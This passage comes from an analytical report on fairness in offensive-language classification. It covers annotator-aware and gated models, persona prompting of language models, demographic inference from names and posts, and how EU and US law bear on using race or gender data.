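Without the "unclear" label, the correlation with disagreement in testing disappeared, probably because most of the disagreement had involved that label. Even with all three labels, a regression on four properties of the data explained only 19% of the variation in the gain. A developer also can't check how much people disagree about new texts until several people have labelled them.

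In one example, annotators' attributes helped only a little under conditions that should have been ideal, with mean disagreement of 0.21 in training and 0.75 in testing. Adding the attributes raised a simple model's AUC from 64.7 to 66.0 out of 100. Shuffling them between annotators gave 64.5, so the gain depended on having the right ones. BERTweet, a network pretrained on tweets, reached 78.0 on the same data from the text alone, which was about ten times the gain from adding attributes to the simple model. Adding attributes to BERTweet gave only 78.2.

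### A correction that acts when the text model is unsure

Cai and Zafarani then designed a model that uses the attributes selectively. Its gate has a different purpose from Han and colleagues' gate, which chooses an encoder by the speaker's group. It works as follows:

1. A classifier trained only on text produces a score for each label, z_text. Its weights then stay fixed.
2. A small network takes the text and the annotator's attributes and produces a correction to those scores, r.
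3. The model calculates how uncertain the text classifier is. It applies the disagreement formula to the predicted probabilities, which gives a number u between 0 and 1.
4. The final scores are z_text + αr, where α = σ((u − τ)/T). The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

τ determines how much uncertainty is needed for the correction to take effect, and T determines how sharply the correction increases around that point. With the settings used for BERTweet on POPQUORN, a second dataset, α is 0.08 when the text classifier gives its preferred label a probability of 99%, 0.25 at 95% and 0.97 at 60%. An annotator's attributes therefore hardly affect the prediction when the text classifier is nearly certain, but they get almost full weight in a close case.

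The table gives AUC on both datasets, with the change from the text-only model in brackets.

| Dataset and model | Text only | Attributes added to the input | Gated correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POPQUORN, BERTweet | 71.55 | 73.94 (+2.39) | 75.71 (+4.16) |
| POPQUORN, ToxDect-roberta | 71.68 | 71.46 (−0.22) | 73.73 (+2.05) |
| MHS, BERTweet | 87.07 | 87.22 (+0.15) | 87.39 (+0.32) |
| MHS, ToxDect-roberta | 86.86 | 86.75 (−0.11) | 87.02 (+0.16) |

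The gated model did best in all four rows. As intended, the improvement came mainly from comments where annotators disagreed or the text classifier was unsure. The correction could make predictions worse on comments where all annotators agreed.

However, the gate may not explain the improvement. When Cai and Zafarani removed it from BERTweet on MHS and always applied the full correction, AUC rose slightly, from 87.39 to 87.50, while F1 fell from 77.3 to 76.9. Keeping the correction separate from the text classifier seems to matter more, because strong signals from the text then can't overwhelm it.

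### Groups and individuals

The gains on POPQUORN are more than ten times those on MHS, perhaps partly because the researchers split the two datasets differently. On MHS, the test annotators did not appear in the training data. POPQUORN has only 262 annotators, too few to set some aside, so the same people labelled both the training and the test comments. The dataset records each annotator's age, education, gender, occupation and race, and many annotators may be the only person with their combination of the five. A model could then learn that a particular person is strict without learning anything about how older people or women judge comments.

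Shuffling the attributes doesn't show whether the gain comes from the annotator's group or from the individual annotator, because it breaks the label's link to both. POPQUORN also contains many comments chosen because people disagreed about them, which would increase the gain in either case.

The ecological fallacy is treating a group's average as a fact about each of its members. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the annotators over 50 call 70% of comments offensive and the other half call 30% offensive, for an average of 50%. Half of the younger annotators call 60% offensive and the other half 20%, for an average of 40%. A model given only the age group will predict that every older annotator is stricter than the younger ones, but the older annotators who flag 30% of comments are more lenient than the younger ones who flag 60%.

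*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023) applied this argument to text classification. According to *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026), the 2023 paper showed that differences between individual annotators are often larger than differences between demographic groups. Similarly, in the trials that added speakers' attributes, a summary of someone's earlier tweets was more useful than their age or gender.

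### Describing the annotator in a prompt

Asking a language model to answer as a certain kind of person is even less reliable. Cai and Zafarani gave three models with about 7 billion parameters an annotator's "personal background" and asked how that annotator would probably label a comment. In five of six tests, AUC was lower than with a prompt that left out the background, by as much as 8 points. Training a very small language model on labels accompanied by written descriptions worked better. On POPQUORN, the descriptions raised its AUC from 61.4 to 69.0, but BERTweet scored higher using only the text.

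Sun and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion in *Sociodemographic Prompting Is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments with LLMs*. According to Kamruzzaman and colleagues, the models agreed most with White annotators about politeness and offensiveness, and describing the annotator in the prompt rarely improved agreement. Race may not be the main reason for such differences, though. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) examined about 220,000 annotations in five datasets and found that the effect of race was inconsistent, and that the difficulty of the text, the annotator's sensitivity and the agreement within a group explained more than race did.

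Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested whether a fuller description would help. They gave five models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, every combination of the attributes recorded in five datasets and asked how "a person of" that description would rate a text. They measured agreement with kappa, giving partial credit for near misses.

On toxicity, four of the five models did better with a short description of the annotator than with none. Mistral's kappa rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the annotator's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. Using all eight attributes never gave the best result. Descriptions hurt performance more on politeness. When the prompt gave the annotator's race, DeepSeek's kappa fell by more than half, to 0.101, and Llama's fell by about 0.1, to 0.252.

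They conclude that agreement peaks at one to three attributes, but the comparison favours short descriptions. Eight attributes form 92 combinations of one, two or three, but only one of all eight. The best of 92 attempts will usually beat a single attempt even if length makes no difference. Marchenko and Somov's search for better instructions had the same problem. Still, for most models the full description was significantly worse on toxicity, so picking the best of many combinations can't fully explain the result.

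They also found that an attribute's overall influence on human labels didn't predict whether it would help a model. They propose that it matters more whether the groups within an attribute treat the same words as signs of toxicity. If liberals and conservatives react to the same words in opposite ways, it may be hard for a model to combine politics with several other attributes in one imagined person.

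A persona can also lead a model to make errors that real members of the group don't make. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, told Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini to act as annotators with particular identities and gave them 1,200 statements about six groups. For statements about Muslims, for example, they compared a Muslim persona with a Catholic one. Personas from the targeted group were more accurate overall and missed less hate, but with one exception they also wrongly flagged more harmless statements. Suvarna and colleagues found the reverse among people: non-members usually saw harm where members saw none. The two studies used different texts and questions, but a developer shouldn't assume that a persona can stand in for an annotator from the group.

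### What predicting annotators does for speakers

AUC and kappa measure how closely a model's predictions match annotators' labels, so a model can score well by reproducing the annotators' mistakes. Predicting an annotator's labels better therefore doesn't show that the model treats speakers more fairly.

Suppose five people label a harmless AAE tweet. Four mistake a phrase for an insult and label the tweet offensive, while the fifth, who speaks AAE, does not. A model given only the text can at best assign each annotator an 80% chance of choosing "offensive". A model that is also given which annotator speaks AAE could predict all five labels correctly, and its AUC would rise. But if the platform takes a majority vote of the predictions, it will still remove the tweet, and the false positive rate for AAE speakers will stay the same.

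Such predictions could help the speaker if the platform gave more weight to the fifth annotator. The platform would need training labels from enough people who know AAE, but the datasets here record annotators' race, not whether they speak the dialect. It would also have to measure false positives separately for each dialect, using labels from people who understand both, because it can't tell from the predictions' accuracy whether the gap has narrowed.

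## Where attribute data come from and when they may be used

In the trials so far, each text came labeled with a dialect, gender or age. A platform that conditions on the speaker needs that information whenever it classifies a new post. It also has to choose whether to condition on the speaker's race or the dialect of the text, and good evidence of one can be poor evidence of the other.

### Asking people

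Self-reported attributes are the usual standard for checking other sources, but platforms rarely have self-reported race. Sap and colleagues had to rely on a survey in which 4,132 people gave both their race and their Twitter handle.

Some people disclose their attributes in public. In *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, Wyss and Overdorf (2025) collected Reddit flair, a tag users can display next to their names in a particular forum. They sorted 6,982 users into women, men and trans people, and dropped anyone whose flair fitted more than one label. They couldn't tell whether a flair described someone's sex or gender.

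A platform may also hold an age or gender that the user entered at sign-up, a short profile text, or guesses from its advertising software. Outsiders can't check most of these records. Profile texts seem to help a little with inference. In *Polarization by Default* (2026), two language models that inferred Twitter users' demographics agreed with each other 79% of the time when they saw the profile as well as posts, and 70% when they saw only posts. (Agreement isn't accuracy, because both models may rely on the same stereotype.)

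### Guessing from names and addresses

*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) compared several tools' guesses of the race of 17,998 North Carolina voters with the voters' self-reported race. The census tracts in the second row are neighbourhoods of a few thousand people each.

| Tool | Information used | Voters labelled | Correct, among those labelled | Correct, among Black voters labelled |
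| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WRU | Surname | 99.9% | 63.5% | 16.7% |
| WRU | Surname and census tract | 99.6% | 74.1% | 62.8% |
| rethnicity | Full name | 100% | 73.7% | 71.5% |
| pyethnicity | Full name | 100% | 78.5% | 64.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Full name and country | 50.5% | 89.3% | 67.2% |

With surnames alone, WRU labelled 82% of Black voters White. Adding the neighbourhood helped a lot, presumably because many American neighbourhoods are segregated. For the same reason, neighbourhood data are least useful for people who live where their group is rare.

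Haiku looks the most accurate only because it gave no label for half the voters. Pyethnicity was slightly more accurate on the voters that both tools labelled (90.0% against 89.3%). Haiku labelled only a quarter of Black voters, so it correctly identified 16.8% of all Black voters in the sample.

### Guessing from the text

Scores from Sap and colleagues' dialect detector correlated at 0.61 with the AAE group in the Blodgett corpus, but at only 0.21 with self-reported African American race in the survey. The scores therefore account for about 4% of the variation in self-reported race.

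The low correlation makes inferred dialect a poor substitute for race, but it doesn't prove that the detector misjudges dialect. Many African Americans use AAE only sometimes or never, and only 374 of the people surveyed were African American, which also lowers the correlation.

Audio gives a classifier more evidence of dialect than a tweet does, because a tweet shows pronunciation only through its spelling. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), 89% of the recordings that a classifier labelled AAE were AAE, and it identified 94.7% of the AAE recordings in a verified test set.

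Language models can try to infer race directly. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had reported their demographics in a survey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the author's race right 79% of the time, the same as always answering "White". It correctly identified 96% of White authors, 22% of Hispanic authors and 17% of Black authors. It did better on gender, where it was right 69% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer for 76% to 99% of posts, depending on the attribute.

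A long history of posts reveals much more. According to *SPARC* (2026), Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models could infer personal attributes from 520 real Reddit profiles. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how models combine indirect hints from many ordinary posts to infer age, income and occupation. So a platform might learn a lot about its most active users but almost nothing about new ones.

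Newer models can still be badly wrong about a short text. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness, written by a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, and asked the models to match each answer to its writer. Random guessing would get a third of the matches right on average.

| Model | Matches correct | 17-year-old's answer given to an adult | 17-year-old's age right with no options given | Average stated confidence when matching |
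| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 8% | 26% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 29% | 33% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 50% | 17% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 81% | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 81% | 0% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 90% | 0% | 88% |

The boy had written formally ("Happiness is a concept that has numerous interpretations"), and most models treated the formality as a sign of maturity. When Lee told Claude Fable 5 that the answers came from a community-college biology final, its accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. The models' stated confidence did little to help spot mistakes. Three of the models reported higher confidence when they were wrong, and only Claude Fable 5 reported slightly higher confidence when it was right.

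Lee chose three texts whose style contradicts the writers' ages, so they aren't representative, even with hundreds of runs. Lee also didn't compare the model with human guessers. The study shows that a model can be confidently wrong about a writer's age, but not how often this happens.

### A post that gets the wrong group's model

In the earlier example of an ambiguous word, a text containing the word had a 50% probability of being offensive if a minority speaker wrote it and 80% if a majority speaker did. A model that ignored the speaker's group gave 75% in both cases.

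Suppose a Black speaker named Johnson posts a harmless text with that word. More White than Black Americans have this surname, so a surname tool labels the speaker White. The classifier then uses the majority's model and returns 80%. If the platform removes everything above 78%, it takes the post down, but it would have left the post up if the model had ignored the speaker's group.

Wrong guesses also shrink the average benefit. With a 50% threshold, the false positive rate for minority speakers was 20% without conditioning and zero with the correct group. Surname-only WRU misses 83% of Black voters. If everyone it misses gets the majority's model, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the text, the false positive rate is 0.83 × 20%, or 17%. With census tracts, WRU misses 37%, which gives 7%. (Averaging over the groups when the guess is uncertain, as the gated model can, would limit the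 damage.)

Dialect can be hard to infer from the text when the only clue is the phrase that the dialect is meant to help classify, as in "I saw his ass yesterday". A detector that treats "ass" as a sign of AAE may get this sentence right, but it will also tend to send insults containing the word to the AAE model when the speaker uses SAE.

### People who don't fit the categories

Pipal and colleagues also sampled 2,000 voters who had chosen some other racial category, including American Indian and multiracial voters. None of the tools could output those categories. Pipal and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of scholars in which every gender tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents. A classifier with one component per group would have no suitable component for these people, even if they told the platform their race or gender.

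Dividing people into more categories soon leaves few people in each. In Pagan and colleagues' panel of 1,000 people, 1.7% were Asian and 1.6% were aged 18 to 24. If the two attributes are unrelated, the expected number of Asian people aged 18 to 24 in the panel is about 0.3. Broad categories, however, hide differences within a group. Dorn and colleagues point out that AAE covers many varieties that differ by region, gender and migration history. A single AAE component treats them all alike.

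A speaker's dialect may change from one message to the next, while their race stays the same. A platform that chose the model by race would send a Black speaker's SAE posts to the AAE component and a White speaker's AAE posts to the SAE component. Labelling each message by dialect avoids this, but the platform then depends on a dialect detector again.

People may also misreport their group on purpose. If a moderation system allows a slur when members of the group it targets use it, a harasser has a reason to claim membership. The surveys above can't show how common this would be, because respondents had nothing to gain from a false answer.

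### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of some attributes more than others. Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits processing data "revealing racial or ethnic origin" and data about religion, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, and Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists others, including substantial public interest and research. Age and gender aren't special categories, so only the ordinary rules for personal data apply to them.

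In case C-184/20 (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 of the GDPR also covers data that reveal a sensitive attribute indirectly. A stored dialect label that points to someone's ethnic origin could therefore fall under the article, although the link between dialect and origin is loose.

The EU AI Act has a separate allowance for correcting bias, which used to cover only providers of high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

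Article 4a lets a developer process special categories of data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, under conditions that include these:

- Other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- No other party receives or gets access to the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

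These conditions suit an audit or a training run, which needs the attribute only for a limited time, but they suit conditioning poorly because a conditioned classifier needs it for as long as it runs. A developer could argue that conditioning itself corrects bias, but would have to explain why balanced training, which doesn't need the attributes of new speakers, wasn't enough. Sending a user's race to another company's language model would also seem to break the rule on access. Relying on explicit consent seems more plausible for conditioning on race, but the platform would then need another model for everyone who refuses.

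The extension also does not require anyone outside the high-risk category to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must do so, but according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), that duty now starts in December 2027 for systems in areas such as recruitment and in August 2028 for those in regulated products.

The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR itself. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a proposed exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets. As of 1 July 2026, the proposal still had to go through the legislative process, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

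### US law

American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute such as race. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. A hiring classifier that ignores race but rejects Black applicants more often because of their dialect may have a disparate impact. Giving the classifier each applicant's race might narrow the gap, but doing so may be disparate treatment.

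Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits both disparate treatment and disparate impact in employment. Since 1991 it has also barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, by race or sex. If a text classifier counts as such a test, the 1991 rule would prohibit the separate thresholds that Lipton and colleagues proved optimal.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had broken the law by discarding the results of a firefighter promotion exam because of the race of those who did well. The court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to people of every race. Under that reasoning, using race to check or retrain a classifier seems easier to justify than using it to score an individual, though the case did not involve machine learning.

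In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so workers can still sue. Title VII covers only employment, so it doesn't apply when a platform removes users' posts.

### Auditing, training and deciding

An audit needs attributes for only a sample of speakers and doesn't need to use them in any decision. It can even work without knowing any individual's race for certain, depending on the method. Pipal and colleagues used the tools' guesses to estimate a gap they already knew. In their sample, 73.3% of the Black voters were registered Democrats, compared with 20.4% of the White voters. Treating each guess as the truth understated this 52.9-point gap by 36% to 65%, because every guessed group contained people from other groups.

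BIRDiE estimated the gap at 54.1 points. It uses a probability for each race instead of a single guess, and it models race and outcome together. It assumes that a person's name provides no further information about the outcome once their race and location are known.

An audit that guesses speakers' attributes could likewise make a text classifier seem fairer than it is. If guessing shrank the error gap by the same proportions, a 10-point gap in false positive rates would be measured as 3.5 to 6.4 points.

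Balanced training needs an attribute label for every training text, but none once the classifier is trained. It can tolerate some wrong labels, though Landeiro and Culotta found that they weaken the correction. Removal methods can sometimes use profiles instead of labels. Conditioning requires much more accurate attributes, because a mistake about one person directly affects the decision about that person, and better estimates for the group don't correct it.

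### Whether to collect the data

The best argument for collecting attributes is that a platform can't measure its error gaps without them, and that inferring them fails most often for some of the groups an audit is meant to protect. Models can also favor some groups when they have no attribute data. Pagan and colleagues had three language models repeatedly choose 10 posts out of 100 to recommend. When the models had no information about the authors, Black authors' share of the chosen posts was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points below their share of the rest in all three. Adding the authors' demographics to prompts that already included likes and follower counts changed little. This supports collecting attributes for audits more than it supports including them in prompts.

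The main argument against using attribute data is that a file of users' race, religion or sexuality can do serious harm if it leaks, or if the platform or a government later uses it for something else. Inferring the attributes avoids asking people, but it makes the privacy problem worse, because people can't refuse or correct a guess they don't know about. Khan and colleagues call large-scale inference a major privacy threat, and Staab and colleagues did not release their dataset of Reddit profiles because it was too sensitive.

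Consent is easy to mishandle even in a very small study. The three people in Lee's study wrote their answers for a class, before anyone had planned the research. The signed originals have since been lost, there is no record of consent to research, and Lee is now asking the writers for permission.

Agreeing to one use of an attribute doesn't mean agreeing to others. Someone may be happy to state their race in a survey that checks a classifier for bias, but not want the classifier to consider it every time they post. To check for bias, a platform could ask a panel of volunteers for their attributes and leave everyone else's unrecorded. About 400 harmless posts from each group, all by different people, would be enough to measure a 10-point gap in false positive rates to within about five points.
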